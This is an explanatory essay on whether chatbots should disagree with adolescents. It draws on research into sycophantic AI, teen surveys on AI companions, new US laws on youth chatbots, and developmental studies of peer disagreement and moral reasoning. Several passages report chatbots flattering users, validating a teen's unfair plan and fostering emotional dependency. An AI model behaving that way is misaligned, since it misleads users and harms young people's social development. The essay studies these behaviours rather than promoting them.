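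Reassurance is harder to notice because it looks like good care. The principles require warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warmer can also make it more agreeable. But OpenAI may not train its models that way, and the principles also require respect.

Under the principles, the model should also err on the side of caution when it is uncertain. The argument from hidden distress implies that it is almost always uncertain, since any complaint about a friend might conceal something worse. Applying the rule strictly would turn every emotional conversation into a safety conversation, but applying it only when there is some sign of danger would miss some of the users who only hint at their distress. A middle course is for the model to ask a question, such as "Has something else happened today?", before comforting or arguing. This takes an ordinary user a few seconds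 to answer and gives a distressed one a chance to say more.

Good overall safety scores can hide losses like this. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) compared how models behaved with simulated teenagers and adults. On average, the models showed more helpful behavior and less harmful behavior with teenagers, but they also engaged in more "unhealthy cognitive behaviors" with them. The comparison does not establish that softening was the cause. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, its new under-18 evaluations cover areas such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. A chatbot could do well in all of these areas and still tell the girl that she has every right to post the secret.

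## The case for leaving disagreement to people

Even if a chatbot talked the girl out of posting the secret, its only information about her friend would be what she had typed. People who would leave disagreement to humans start from this limit. They think disagreement teaches because it comes from someone with needs, moods and a stake in the relationship. They think a chatbot should stay a tool, good for looking things up or wording a message, and should send a minor back to the people involved without flattering her or arguing with her.

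### What a friend brings to a quarrel

Suppose the girl confronts her friend. The friend might say she was worried and told only one person, who then told the class. The girl could not have learned that from a chatbot. The friend might also cry or refuse to talk for days, and the girl would have to cope with that even if she had the better argument. If she goes too far, she could lose the friendship. With a chatbot, she can rephrase the question until she likes the answer, or close the app, and have nothing to repair afterwards.

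A chatbot that disagreed with her more would change little of this, because it still wouldn't need anything from her. *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), a viewpoint article in JAMA Pediatrics, lists the related risk that relationships with AI often involve no negotiation or sacrifice.

The social psychologist Anat Perry defends this kind of friction in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in Science on the study by Cheng and colleagues. Perry told Scientific American, in an interview for *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, that friction with real people "doesn't make us feel good" but "we learn from it". Perry argued that the more distorted feedback people get, the less they know how to get along in the real social world.

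A company could answer that complaint about flattery by building a less flattering chatbot. Perry accepts that developers could in principle optimize AI for people's long-term development. But in a passage that Neuroscience News quotes, Perry says such goals don't naturally fit with engagement-based metrics and doubts that market incentives will produce a solution. So Perry's argument supports leaving disagreement to people only if companies can't or won't build a chatbot whose objections serve the user.

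### How a chatbot could displace practice

The displacement argument applies even if the chatbot doesn't flatter its users. An adolescent has limited time and only so many troubles to talk over, and she may not go to a friend with the ones she takes to a chatbot.

Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, made this argument in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health in 2026 with four co-authors, two of them high school students aged 16 and 17. According to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, they call it "relational displacement" when conversations with AI replace conversations with people. Adolescents who advised them gave examples such as turning to a chatbot for validation after an argument with a partner, or asking it about homework instead of messaging a classmate.

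Ha and colleagues also warn of "maladaptive relational learning", in which young people come to expect friends and partners to reply instantly and validate them steadily, as a chatbot does. Susana Ortega, a student co-author, said that if you always get full satisfaction, "you don't have learning experience with challenges or obstacles". Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, propose a similar process for users in general, which they call "norm leakage", in which people used to giving orders to a compliant machine may carry the habit over to other people.

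A chatbot that disagreed more might give adolescents more realistic expectations, but it would not restore the conversations they no longer have with friends, and it could even replace more of them. Suppose a girl has ten troubles a month to talk over, and she gains one unit of social skill from each one she discusses with a friend. If she takes two of them to a flattering chatbot and learns nothing from it, she gains eight units. A chatbot that argues well teaches her half a unit each time, but she finds it so useful that she brings it six troubles. She then gains four units from friends and three from the chatbot, for a total of seven. In this invented example, the chatbot that argues well leaves her worse off than the flattering one if she brings it more than four troubles.

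The argument's weak point is its assumption that young users would confide more in a chatbot that challenges them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, adult participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. If adolescents react the same way, a chatbot that disagrees would displace fewer conversations with people than one that flatters, and most of the case against it would no longer hold.

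Classroom studies offer some direct evidence that AI displaces interaction with other people. In the research Saha and colleagues reviewed, students who worked with AI "peers" reported weaker social cohesion. Elsewhere, children asked an AI questions they would otherwise have asked classmates, and quieter students asked their teachers even less than before. These studies concern shared schoolwork, though, and a child who stops asking a classmate about fractions may still argue and make up with him at lunch.

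### What surveys can and cannot show

Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media. They described AI companions as digital friends or characters for personal conversation, including ChatGPT or Claude when used that way. Of those surveyed, 72% had tried a companion. Among these users, 33% had chosen to discuss something important or serious with a companion instead of a person: 17% once or twice, 12% occasionally and 4% frequently. That is about 24% of all respondents who had ever done so and 3% who did so frequently.

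Eighty percent of users spent more time with friends than with AI companions, 13% spent about equal time and 6% spent more time with companions. In the press release for the survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, described "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines". The survey doesn't support a claim that broad. A smaller group may well be doing this, and the 6% are the obvious candidates.

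Even the 33% doesn't measure lost practice. An adolescent who told a chatbot about a breakup may have told a friend the next day. Without the chatbot, others might have told nobody, since 12% of users said one reason they used companions was that they could say things they wouldn't tell friends or family. Companions may even have helped some users practice, since 11% said they had used skills practiced with one to apologize or resolve a conflict in real life. That figure is based only on the adolescents' own impressions, not on reports from the other people involved.

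It is similarly unclear whether heavy AI use makes young people lonely or lonely young people turn to AI. In the 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 54% of the 9- to 17-year-olds who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media acknowledges that a single survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review, cites a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. Distress therefore seems to come first in at least some cases, though heavy use could then make it worse.

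A study led by Ha may provide better evidence. The researchers are recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners, and will collect data from their phones for 18 months to see whether a change in digital habits comes before or after a change in a relationship. There is little evidence so far. Hopelab's *We still have time* reports that less than 15% of the developmental research on adolescents and AI addresses mental health, and that even fewer studies cover companionship or social development.

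### A tool that sends her back

A chatbot on this model might reply to the 14-year-old: "I've only heard your side, and she's the one who knows why she told. I can help you write to her. Is there someone who knows you both and could talk it through with you tonight?" This reply points her to other people to bring the quarrel back to the person it concerns, whereas the protective reply did so to keep her safe.

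Chatbots don't reliably make even the simplest kind of referral. Among the children and adolescents in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey who had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, 39% said a chatbot had ever told them where to find mental health support. The share was 48% among those who often or sometimes felt lonely. Not all of them needed such help, but a chatbot meant to refer users elsewhere would have to do so much more often.

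It may also be hard to keep a chatbot only a tool. *Tool or Companion?* argues that conversational AI should not become a substitute for accountable human relationships, but warns that emotional reliance can grow out of a practical exchange, such as a request for technical support. A girl who asks for help with the wording of a message may be telling the chatbot about her parents' divorce twenty minutes later. A label on the product won't prevent that, so the chatbot would have to detect the shift and respond to it.

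Like the protective reply, a bare referral doesn't answer her if she asks outright whether posting the secret is fair. A sensible version of this position would let the chatbot tell her once, with a reason, that she shouldn't post it, and then turn to the people involved. That concedes something to the advocates of challenge, but the two sides would still disagree about whether the chatbot should go on to argue with her for half an hour.

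### Restrictions on companions

Common Sense Media advises against AI companions for under-18s, and in 2025 it backed legislation to ban them for minors. Its reasons are mostly about safety. Its testers easily got sexual material and dangerous advice from the products, and it objects to designs that foster emotional dependency. Robb and Mann limit this advice to the products as they are now. They also ask companies to support features that strengthen human connection, such as conversation practice for people with social anxiety.

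Character.AI, a large company whose users talk with invented characters, has already closed its main product to minors. It banned open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, after lawsuits alleging links to teen suicides, as Common Sense Media's slide presentation of *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* notes.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on October 28, 2026 that bans twelve categories of chatbot features for minors. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires providers to check users' ages (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The banned features include pretending to be human and building emotional dependency (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026), as well as pretending to be a friend (Yanes, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, 2026). The attorney general can seek penalties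 of up to $25,000. The bill's definition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), is not limited to products that companies market as companions.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a package of child-protection laws on September 10, 2026. The package includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Xinhua reports that developers must also publish yearly child-safety risk assessments and submit their products to independent audits.

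A Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills in August 2026, covering chatbots among other things. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and the two chambers still had to settle their differences. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff had introduced another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship.

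New York's ban on posing as a friend comes closest to the idea that a chatbot should stay a tool. The ban still allows disagreement, because a chatbot can tell the girl, without claiming to be her friend, that posting the secret would be unfair. Session limits free up time, but she might spend it watching videos.

### Adolescents with nobody safe to argue with

Sending young people back to other people assumes that they have someone suitable to talk to. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that AI can help adolescents who live in rural areas, are disabled or LGBTQIA+, or have little access to counseling. In *The adaptive ecological trap*, an interview study of adolescents' dependence on AI, a ninth-grade girl said her parents might lecture her if she told them about some of her worries. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 14% of respondents who often felt lonely would take their feelings to a chatbot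 first, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely.

This objection is serious because a chatbot can't displace a friend a boy doesn't have. If nobody else will tell him that his plan is unfair, hearing it from a chatbot is better than not hearing it. A standard referral could even do harm. For example, a gay teenager with hostile parents should not get "talk to your parents" as a default answer.

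Displacement can still harm him despite this objection. He has had less practice with people than others his age, and a chatbot that relieves his loneliness may also reduce the pressure to find someone. It is probably best to let the chatbot discuss the problem with him properly while helping him look for a safe person, such as a counselor, a cousin or the members of a club. Ha and colleagues also want schools and communities to pay for relationship education and counseling, because without them a chatbot may have nobody to send him to.

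### Moving to less protected products

Minors who lose access to one chatbot may open another. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, lists age verification and blanket bans among the ineffective approaches lawmakers have copied from social media, and warns against cutting children off from useful tools. Adolescents told Ha's team that age verification doesn't work. Robb and Mann found that some companion platforms that claim to be for adults rely on users to state their own age.

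How much this matters depends on how many minors switch to another product and how much more dangerous it is. Suppose a ban shuts 100 adolescents out of a chatbot, and the alternative is four times as dangerous. If 20 switch and the rest stop using chatbots, total harm falls by a fifth. If 30 switch, it rises by a fifth. Researchers could measure the real share after Character.AI's change, if they can trace where its young users went.

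A law that covers every provider leaves minors fewer alternatives than a single company's ban, if the state can enforce it against small and foreign companies. The objection that minors will switch to other chatbots is also weaker when a chatbot stays open to them and only declines to be their friend. Some adolescents will leave a chatbot that keeps suggesting they talk to someone else, but they can still come back for help with homework, and the chatbot can then repeat the suggestion.

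## Whether disagreement improves children's reasoning and moral judgment

People who want chatbots to challenge minors, and people who would leave that to friends, both assume that disagreement teaches something. The idea owes much to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who argued in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932) that young children treat rules as commands from adults and think being fair means obeying. Older children, he argued, see rules as agreements that people make and can change. Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, a textbook chapter, says Piaget concluded from watching children play marbles that they learn this more from each other than from adults.

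Kruger (1992), in *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning*, explains why Piaget thought disagreement between equals matters. A child who disagrees with an adult tends to give way, and then has no reason to think further. Two friends have similar authority and competence, so each has to take the other's view into account and find a solution that fits both. Piaget therefore claimed both that disagreement helps and that it helps more when it comes from an equal.

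Piaget thought children under 8 or 9 judged right and wrong only by authority. But Vaish and Tomasello point out in *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality* that he counted only judgments children could put into words. He may therefore have missed what younger children understood but could not explain.

### Can two wrong answers produce a right one?

If an adult lays two sticks of equal length side by side and then slides one to the right, many 5-year-olds will say that the moved stick is now longer because it extends further on the right. Another child may look at the left end and say the other stick is longer. Both are wrong, so neither can learn the answer by copying the other. But each has noticed something the other missed, and together they could work out that the moved stick gains at one end what it loses at the other, so its length stays the same. Psychologists call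 this understanding conservation.

Willem Doise and Gabriel Mugny used the term socio-cognitive conflict for a clash between two people's answers that pushes each to reconsider. In one of their tasks, children copied a model village onto a base that faced a different way. Doise and Mugny found in 1978 that children improved even when their partner was less advanced, which is hard to explain as imitation. In 1979 they found that pairs of children who saw the problem from opposing sides made more progress than single children who experienced both viewpoints.

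Ames and Murray (1982), in *When Two Wrongs Make a Right*, tested whether disagreement helps children even when both are wrong. They paired young schoolchildren who had failed conservation tasks in opposite ways and asked them to agree on an answer. Some of these children later gave correct answers that neither partner had started with, and the paired children improved more than children who encountered the opposite wrong answer without having to argue about it.

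The evidence is less clear on whether a child has to take part in the argument to benefit. In one conservation experiment, children who worked with a partner improved, but those who only watched did no better than a control group. However, *Conservation through conflict* (1991), a University of British Columbia thesis, concluded that mere exposure to conflicting wrong answers can affect children's reasoning. It tested 136 children aged 5 to 8, half of whom heard stories in which two characters gave such answers.

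A child can recognize the correct answer to a conservation problem once she considers both ends of the stick together, but a 14-year-old has no similar way to check whether she is being fair to her friend.

### A puppet that disagrees about fairness

In *Disagreement, justification, and equitable moral judgments*, Li and Tomasello (2022) tested disagreement on a moral question. Four- and five-year-olds tend to want everyone to get the same amount, even when one person needs or deserves more. Li and Tomasello had 129 children of these ages discuss six short stories with a hedgehog puppet over Zoom. In one story, two girls wanted time with musical instruments, but only one had instruments at home.

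Li and Tomasello randomly varied whether the puppet always agreed or always disagreed with the child, and whether it asked for the child's reasons. The children then judged six new stories about sharing out cookies and punishment, this time without the puppet. In four of the stories, one child deserved more than the other.

| What the puppet did | Share of these choices that favored the more deserving child |
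|---|---|
| Agreed | 24% |
| Agreed and asked for reasons | 36% |
| Disagreed | 45% |
| Disagreed and asked for reasons | 34% |

Only the difference between 24% and 45% was statistically significant. When Li and Tomasello counted only choices that the child also backed with a valid reason, the figures were 19% and 33%, a difference that fell just short of significance. The whole session took about half an hour, so the trial cannot show whether the effect lasts.

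The children may also have learned from the puppet's suggestions. Whenever a child proposed an equal split in a story where one person deserved more, the disagreeing puppet proposed giving that person more, which was the kind of answer that later counted as progress. This makes the study a weaker test of disagreement than Ames and Murray's, in which neither child had the right answer. Li also told Medical Xpress (2022) that the effect might not extend to other moral matters such as social exclusion.

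*What Makes Children Defy Majorities* reports an experiment in which preschoolers in China and Spain heard a majority approve or condemn leaving another child out, then said whom they agreed with and why. The children gave a moral reason in 25% of cases when the majority was unanimous, and nearly twice as often when one person dissented. Hearing someone disagree with a group seems to help young children give reasons of their own, even if nobody has contradicted them personally.

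### A gap the child can bridge

Research on older pupils has mostly used the stage theory of Lawrence Kohlberg, who extended Piaget's work. Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas such as that of Heinz, who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. The scoring depends on a person's reasons, so two people who both say that Heinz should steal can be at different stages. Open Oregon's *Theory of Moral Development* lists six:

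- **Pre-conventional:** avoiding punishment (stage 1), then self-interest (stage 2)
- **Conventional:** living up to what others expect of a good person (stage 3), then law and order (stage 4)
- **Post-conventional:** a social contract (stage 5), then universal ethical principles (stage 6)

Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt tried to move pupils up these stages through classroom debate. The teacher presented a dilemma, let pupils at different stages argue, and then supported arguments one stage above most of the class. In the main trial, which Blatt and Kohlberg published in 1975, pupils aged roughly 11 to 16 met for 18 sessions. The groups with a trained leader gained about a third of a stage on average and kept most of it a year later. Groups that discussed the dilemmas without a leader gained less, which counts against the view that children do best when adults stay out of it.

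The choice of arguments one stage above the child's own came partly from a 1966 experiment by Elliot Turiel, who gave 12- and 13-year-old boys arguments one stage below their own, one stage above or two stages above. Arguments one stage above changed the boys' reasoning most. A child gets nothing new from an argument at her own level and may not understand one far above it.

Moral discussions led by ordinary teachers had mixed results. Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1977), in *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers*, found substantial changes in some classrooms and little or none in others. Change was more likely in classes that held more discussions. In *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?*, Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma (1985) pooled 55 studies of moral education programs in which participants rated written arguments about dilemmas. Dilemma discussion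 programs had an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Across all types of program, the effect was about 0.6 for adults but only about 0.2 for junior high and high school pupils. A company should therefore expect only modest gains in adolescents, even if its chatbot copied a good classroom program.

One stage may also be too large a gap. *The Role of Transactive Discussion in Moral Development* (Berkowitz, 1980) describes a study in which 31 pairs of undergraduates discussed five dilemmas for 45 minutes each. Kohlberg's interview, scored so that one stage equals 100 points, measured their reasoning before and after.

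| Partner's reasoning | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| No partner (control group) | 7.3 |
| At the same level | 11.3 |
| A third of a stage higher | 30.3 |
| Two-thirds of a stage to a full stage higher | 13.2 |

Only the students whose partner reasoned a third of a stage higher gained significantly more than the others. Berkowitz suggests that such a partner's reasoning overlaps enough with the student's own for the student to understand the new part. *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion* also calls the rule of arguing one stage above particularly controversial. However, the best gap may be different for a 12-year-old than for a student, and an earlier pilot, in which seven pairs had only one discussion each, produced no significant development.

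For the girl who wants to post her friend's secret, the gap concerns the reason she gives. If she writes "she did it to me first", she is arguing from tit for tat. She can probably follow an objection about how her other friends would see her, or whether they would trust her with a secret again. A lecture on confidentiality as a universal duty may be correct but have no effect on her.

### Equal standing

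After studying transcripts with John Gibbs, Berkowitz concluded that the successful pairs had more transactive discussion, in which each speaker extends, questions or refutes the other's reasoning. In one such exchange about Heinz, a student argued that stealing isn't morally wrong if Heinz feels it is the right thing to do. The partner asked whether that would also excuse a man who thought it best to shoot everyone wearing a hat. In a non-transactive exchange, two students took turns saying whether a plantation owner should help a runaway slave, and neither addressed the other's reason.

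In a first comparison of two pairs, 32% of statements were transactive in the pair that developed and 6% in the pair that did not. Berkowitz and Gibbs also distinguished successful from unsuccessful pairs in two slightly larger samples, scoring the discussions without knowing which pairs had developed. These are correlations, and the explanation may be that students who are ready to develop argue better. The type of statement also seems to matter. In Berkowitz's preliminary data, restating the partner's view did not predict much development, so a chatbot probably needs to do more than answer "I hear that you feel betrayed" to help a child's reasoning develop.

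Children work on moral reasoning more with each other than with their mothers. In *Transactive Discussions With Peers and Adults*, Kruger and Tomasello (1986) paired 48 girls aged 7 and 11 with a friend or their mother to discuss moral dilemmas. The girls worked on reasoning in a larger share of their turns when they talked to a friend. *Children's moral reasoning with peers and parents* found a similar contrast at ages 4 and 6. Moral judgments were mostly "non-negotiable dictums" in talk with mothers, but open to negotiation with other children.

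Kruger then tested whether the difference affects what children learn. She recruited 48 girls, with an average age of 8.6, from Girl Scout troops around Atlanta and randomly assigned each to discuss two dilemmas with either a friend or her mother until they agreed. Before and after the discussions, Kruger scored the girls' reasoning about fair sharing on a scale where ten points separate neighboring levels. The average score rose from 32.8 to 35.3 among girls who talked to a friend, and from 32.0 to 32.5 among those who talked to their mother. The difference between the groups after the discussions was a medium effect (Cohen's d of about 0.6), but it was barely statistically significant, and the final interview took place right after the discussions.

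That is the most direct support for Piaget's second claim, but Kruger's transcripts complicate it. Mothers mostly asked questions for their daughters to answer, and the amount of this talk had no relation to the girls' later scores (a correlation of 0.02). Some mothers and daughters instead commented on and criticized each other's ideas, as friends do, and the more they did this, the better the girl reasoned afterwards (0.60). So an adult who argues with a child and takes her objections seriously may be able to give her some of the benefits of talking with an equal. However, Kruger defined these styles after looking at the data, and mothers may use the second style more with daughters who already reason well.

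Walker, Hennig and Krettenauer (2000) reached a different conclusion after following children's moral reasoning for four years. They recorded how parents and friends talked with the children, then looked at which children developed most. Li and Tomasello report that transactive talk was not strongly related to development in this study. Children gained more when the other person encouraged them, drew out their opinions, and repeated those opinions back to check understanding. Walker and colleagues recommended "a gentle Socratic style" of questioning.

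The researchers did not assign anyone to a style of talk, so parents may have asked gentler questions of children who were developing quickly. Still, the finding is a reason to temper enthusiasm for argument, because it covers years rather than the minutes covered by Kruger's. Some evidence also suggests that changing how parents talk has an effect. When researchers trained parents to discuss moral issues more openly, their children's moral reasoning advanced faster.

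A chatbot could easily copy the mothers' less successful style by ending every reply with a question and never giving an opinion on the child's answer. The experiments with friends and mothers cannot show whether children would see a chatbot as an equal.

### What survives the criticism of stage theory

Much of this evidence relies on stage scores, and psychologists have disputed the stages for decades. Turiel, whose early experiment supported them, became one of the main critics. He and his colleagues later found that even preschoolers distinguish moral rules from conventions, saying that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it but that wearing the wrong clothes to school would be fine if the rules permitted it. A child who can make that distinction isn't simply deferring to authority. She can follow an objection about harm, so a chatbot that tells her only that something is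 against the rules gives her less of an explanation than she can understand.

Carol Gilligan objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that Kohlberg had developed his stages by studying boys and men and had undervalued care for other people. A girl who won't post a secret because she doesn't want to hurt her friend would probably score at stage 3, below someone who cites the law. Gilligan associated care reasoning with women, but *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, a meta-analysis by Jaffee and Hyde (2000), found that women used it only slightly more than men (Cohen's d = 0.28) and that men used justice reasoning only slightly more than women (d = 0.19). Her criticism of the scoring is more relevant here than her claim about gender, because a quarrel between friends is largely about care.

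Later researchers in Kohlberg's tradition kept part of his theory. *Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* retains the ideas that people construct their own understanding of social life, that changes in this understanding can be real advances, and that adolescents and adults shift from conventional to post-conventional thinking.

If pupils who discussed moral dilemmas in the trials give different reasons from pupils who didn't, then discussion changed their reasoning, even if parts of Kohlberg's stage theory are wrong. Calling that change an improvement does rely on his ranking of the stages. A pupil who argues better about the Heinz dilemma also may not treat her friends better, and the interviews did not measure how pupils behaved.

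### Seeing the quarrel from the friend's side

Robert Selman studied perspective-taking, the ability to work out what another person sees, thinks, wants or feels. In one of his stories, Holly, a good climber, has promised her father not to climb trees and then finds a friend's kitten stuck in one. Selman asked children what Holly, the friend and the father would each think, and whether they would understand each other. The age ranges for the levels he described overlap. The right-hand column applies the levels to an invented case in which a friend has passed on a child's secret.

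| Level and rough age | What the child can do | What she might say about the friend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (3–6) | Often assumes that others see things as she does | "She knows it was mean." |
| 1 (5–9) | Understands that people who know different things think differently | "Maybe she didn't know it was secret." |
| 2 (7–12) | Sees her own conduct through another person's eyes | "She can tell I'm angry, and she thinks I'll get back at her." |
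| 3 (10–15) | Looks at both sides as an outsider would | "Anyone watching would say we both broke a promise." |
| 4 (from about 14) | Considers how groups and shared norms shape each view | "In our class you get attention for knowing secrets, so we both felt that pressure." |

Selman's levels describe how understanding develops, but they don't show that disagreement causes it. A child who can take her friend's perspective when she is calm may also fail to do so when she is furious. The levels are more useful for judging which objections a child can follow. "What would someone who knows you both say?" is a reasonable question for most 14-year-olds, but a 6-year-old probably can't answer it yet. "Did your friend know it was a secret?" is a better start for her.

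### Three years of debating by chat

Adolescents do not automatically use disagreement well. According to Iordanou, young adolescents who debate a social issue with classmates at first focus on explaining their own position and neglect what the other side has said. They pay more attention to the other side's arguments only with sustained practice.

Deanna Kuhn and Amanda Crowell gave pupils three years of such practice, mostly in writing. Their program is the closest human analogue to a chatbot that disagrees. The pupils were 11 or 12 when it began and attended a public middle school in the northeastern United States, where most pupils were Hispanic or African American. The school had divided them into three similar classes. Kuhn and Crowell randomly chose two for the program and kept the third for comparison. The final analysis included 48 pupils from the program and 23 from the comparison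 class.

The program classes met twice a week for 50 minutes and debated four topics a year, such as whether parents should be allowed to teach a child at home. Each topic took about 13 sessions:

1. Pupils who had chosen the same side collected their reasons, then worked out what the other side might say and how to answer it.
2. In pairs, they argued over Google Chat with six opposing pairs, one pair per session for about 25 minutes. While they waited for a reply, they reviewed the arguments on the screen and wrote down how to improve them.
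3. The whole class held a spoken debate, and an adult led a review of which moves had worked. Each pupil then wrote an essay alone.

The comparison class discussed similar issues with a teacher and wrote 14 essays a year instead of four, so it had more practice at the skill Kuhn and Crowell tested, writing an essay on a topic outside the program.

The main measure was whether a pupil addressed the weaknesses of the opposing position as well as the strengths of her own. On a question about teachers' pay, 35% of pupils in both the program and the comparison class did so at the start. After the first, second and third years, the share was 67%, 79% and 79% in the program and 38%, 19% and 29% in the comparison class. On a new question about assisted dying at the end, 73% of pupils in the program and 29% in the comparison class did so.

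Fewer pupils learned to admit a weakness in their own position or a strength in the other. In the third-year essays on teachers' pay, 30% of the program pupils did this, compared with none of the comparison pupils. The program pupils also listed an average of 4.2 questions whose answers would help their argument, while the comparison pupils listed 0.3. A smaller repeat of the study with the next year's intake had similar results. After two years, 73% of the program pupils addressed the opposing side's weaknesses, compared with 38% in a comparison class.

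Randomly selecting among three classes does little to guard against differences between teachers or groups. The program also combined disagreement with teamwork, evidence, review and competition, and Kuhn and Crowell say researchers still have to separate these parts. Later work by Kuhn's group is consistent with the results. *Developing Norms of Argumentation* (Kuhn, Zillmer and colleagues, 2013) found that young adolescents better understood the purpose of counterarguments and evidence after prolonged debate with peers. In *Dialog as a bridge to argumentive writing* (Shi, Matos and Kuhn), sixth graders who had debated electronically for a school year were better at connecting evidence to claims than pupils who had not taken part.

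So young adolescents can learn from written disagreement and apply what they learn to subjects they haven't debated. However, the opponents in Kuhn and Crowell's program were classmates, and each pupil had a partner on the same side. Kuhn and Crowell report that pupils who argued alone did worse, and adolescents usually use chatbots alone. The program also measured how well pupils argued, so it is better evidence for a debating tutor than for a chatbot that advises on friendships.

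### Reasons instead of verdicts, and time to answer

The same objection can make someone think about the problem or worry about looking stupid. Buchs, Darnon and colleagues review when conflict is constructive, ineffective or harmful for learning in *Conflits et apprentissage. Régulation des conflits sociocognitifs et apprentissage*. Researchers in this tradition distinguish between people who try to work out how both answers could make sense and people who try to settle who is more competent. People in the second group may defend their answer regardless or give in without being convinced, and they learn little either way.

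Darnon, Doll and Butera tested this in 2007 with students who read a text and exchanged answers by computer with a partner whose messages were scripted and always disagreed. Some students got objections about the content, which began with words like "I wonder whether the answer should be". Others read "I think you are wrong", followed by the answer. The first group did better on a later test. In a related experiment, students who disagreed with a partner learned more when the instructions said they were there to learn than when the instructions told them to outperform others. When the partner agreed with them, the instructions made no such difference.

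This research favors an objection that gives the girl something to think about, such as how her friend will feel on Monday, over one that tells her she is in the wrong. But the research was on adults, and Li and Tomasello's results don't fit it neatly. Their puppet changed preschoolers' choices without ever explaining why it disagreed. Li and Tomasello suggest that disagreement alone can signal that there is something the child hasn't considered. Reasons therefore may not be essential, at least for young children deciding who gets the cookies.

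Those children also had little time to think when the puppet disagreed and immediately asked them to justify themselves. Li and Tomasello had expected both the disagreement and the request to help, but the combination did no better than either alone. They suspect that it was too much at once, and that the children needed to take in the disagreement before defending their own view. Kuhn and Crowell's pupils could reread an objection and discuss it with a partner before replying, but their essays still did not improve significantly more than the comparison class's until the second year.

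## When conflict helps adolescents and when it harms them

A pupil can soon forget losing a classroom debate about home schooling, but a quarrel with her mother or best friend can disrupt her sleep, damage trust or end the friendship. Research on adolescents' close relationships suggests that harm doesn't simply increase with the amount of conflict. If it did, any challenge a company added to a chatbot would make the product less safe, and advocates of challenge and of protection would disagree only about how much to allow. This research is weaker evidence than the classroom trials, because researchers can't randomly assign adolescents to different levels of conflict at home or with friends.

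### How much conflict, and in what kind of relationship

Adams and Laursen (2007), in *The Correlates of Conflict*, studied disagreements with mothers, fathers and best friends among 469 young people aged 11 to 18. In relationships with few negative qualities, adolescents who had a moderate amount of conflict got higher school grades than those who had little. In worse relationships, moderate conflict was associated with more delinquency and withdrawal, and grades were no higher. Laursen and Hafen (2009), in *Future Directions in the Study of Close Relationships*, report that outcomes got worse even in good relationships once conflict rose above the average.

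Adams and Laursen measured everything at about the same time, so they can't tell what caused what. Adolescents who do well at school may have parents who don't mind an argument. The number of conflicts also depends partly on how often two people see each other. *The Role of Agreeableness, Neuroticism, and Relationship-Specific Features in Self- and Other-Perceptions* found that adolescents who often saw a peer also reported more conflict with that peer, so an adolescent who never argues with a friend may rarely see that friend.

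Studies that follow families over time are less encouraging about conflict. Dotterer, Hoffman and colleagues followed 168 mostly white working- and middle-class families for two years. More conflict between parents and adolescents predicted a relative decline in school achievement, even after the researchers accounted for earlier achievement. But trouble can also lead to conflict. In the same study, among families with less education, low math grades predicted more conflict later. *Do You See What I See?*, with a sample of 497, found that adolescents with more depressive symptoms later had more conflict with their mothers, but the effect was tiny. One standard deviation more symptoms predicted about 0.04 standard deviations more conflict.

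Disagreement may carry risks even when it is polite. In *A Meta‐Analysis of Parent–Adolescent Conflict*, Weymouth, Buehler and colleagues (2016) separated disagreement from hostility and found that both correlated with poorer adjustment, though this again doesn't show that either caused it.

Laursen and Hafen think the way people conduct a conflict matters a great deal. In a constructive conflict, people stay calm or friendly and negotiate an ending. In a coercive one, they get angry and apply pressure until the more powerful person wins. Laursen and Hafen also suggest measuring the costs and benefits of conflict separately, because the same argument can make a girl anxious and teach her to speak up for herself. If they are right, a company could change how its chatbot disagrees to reduce the anxiety while keeping some of the learning. This is a hypothesis, but it gives a reason to doubt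 that every increase in challenge must bring an equal loss of safety.

### What adolescents will argue about

The developmental psychologist Judith Smetana interviewed 102 pupils in grades 5 to 12 and their parents about real conflicts at home, most of which concerned everyday details. Parents appealed to convention. Adolescents understood that argument but rejected it because they thought the matter was theirs to decide.

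*Adolescent‐Parent Conflict in Middle‐Class African American Families* (Smetana and Gaines, 1999) also found, in 95 families, that conflicts over chores, homework and the adolescent's room were fairly frequent but mild. Nearly all ended with the adolescent giving in, although older adolescents did so less often. Adolescents may give in without changing their minds, as Piaget worried children do when they disagree with adults.

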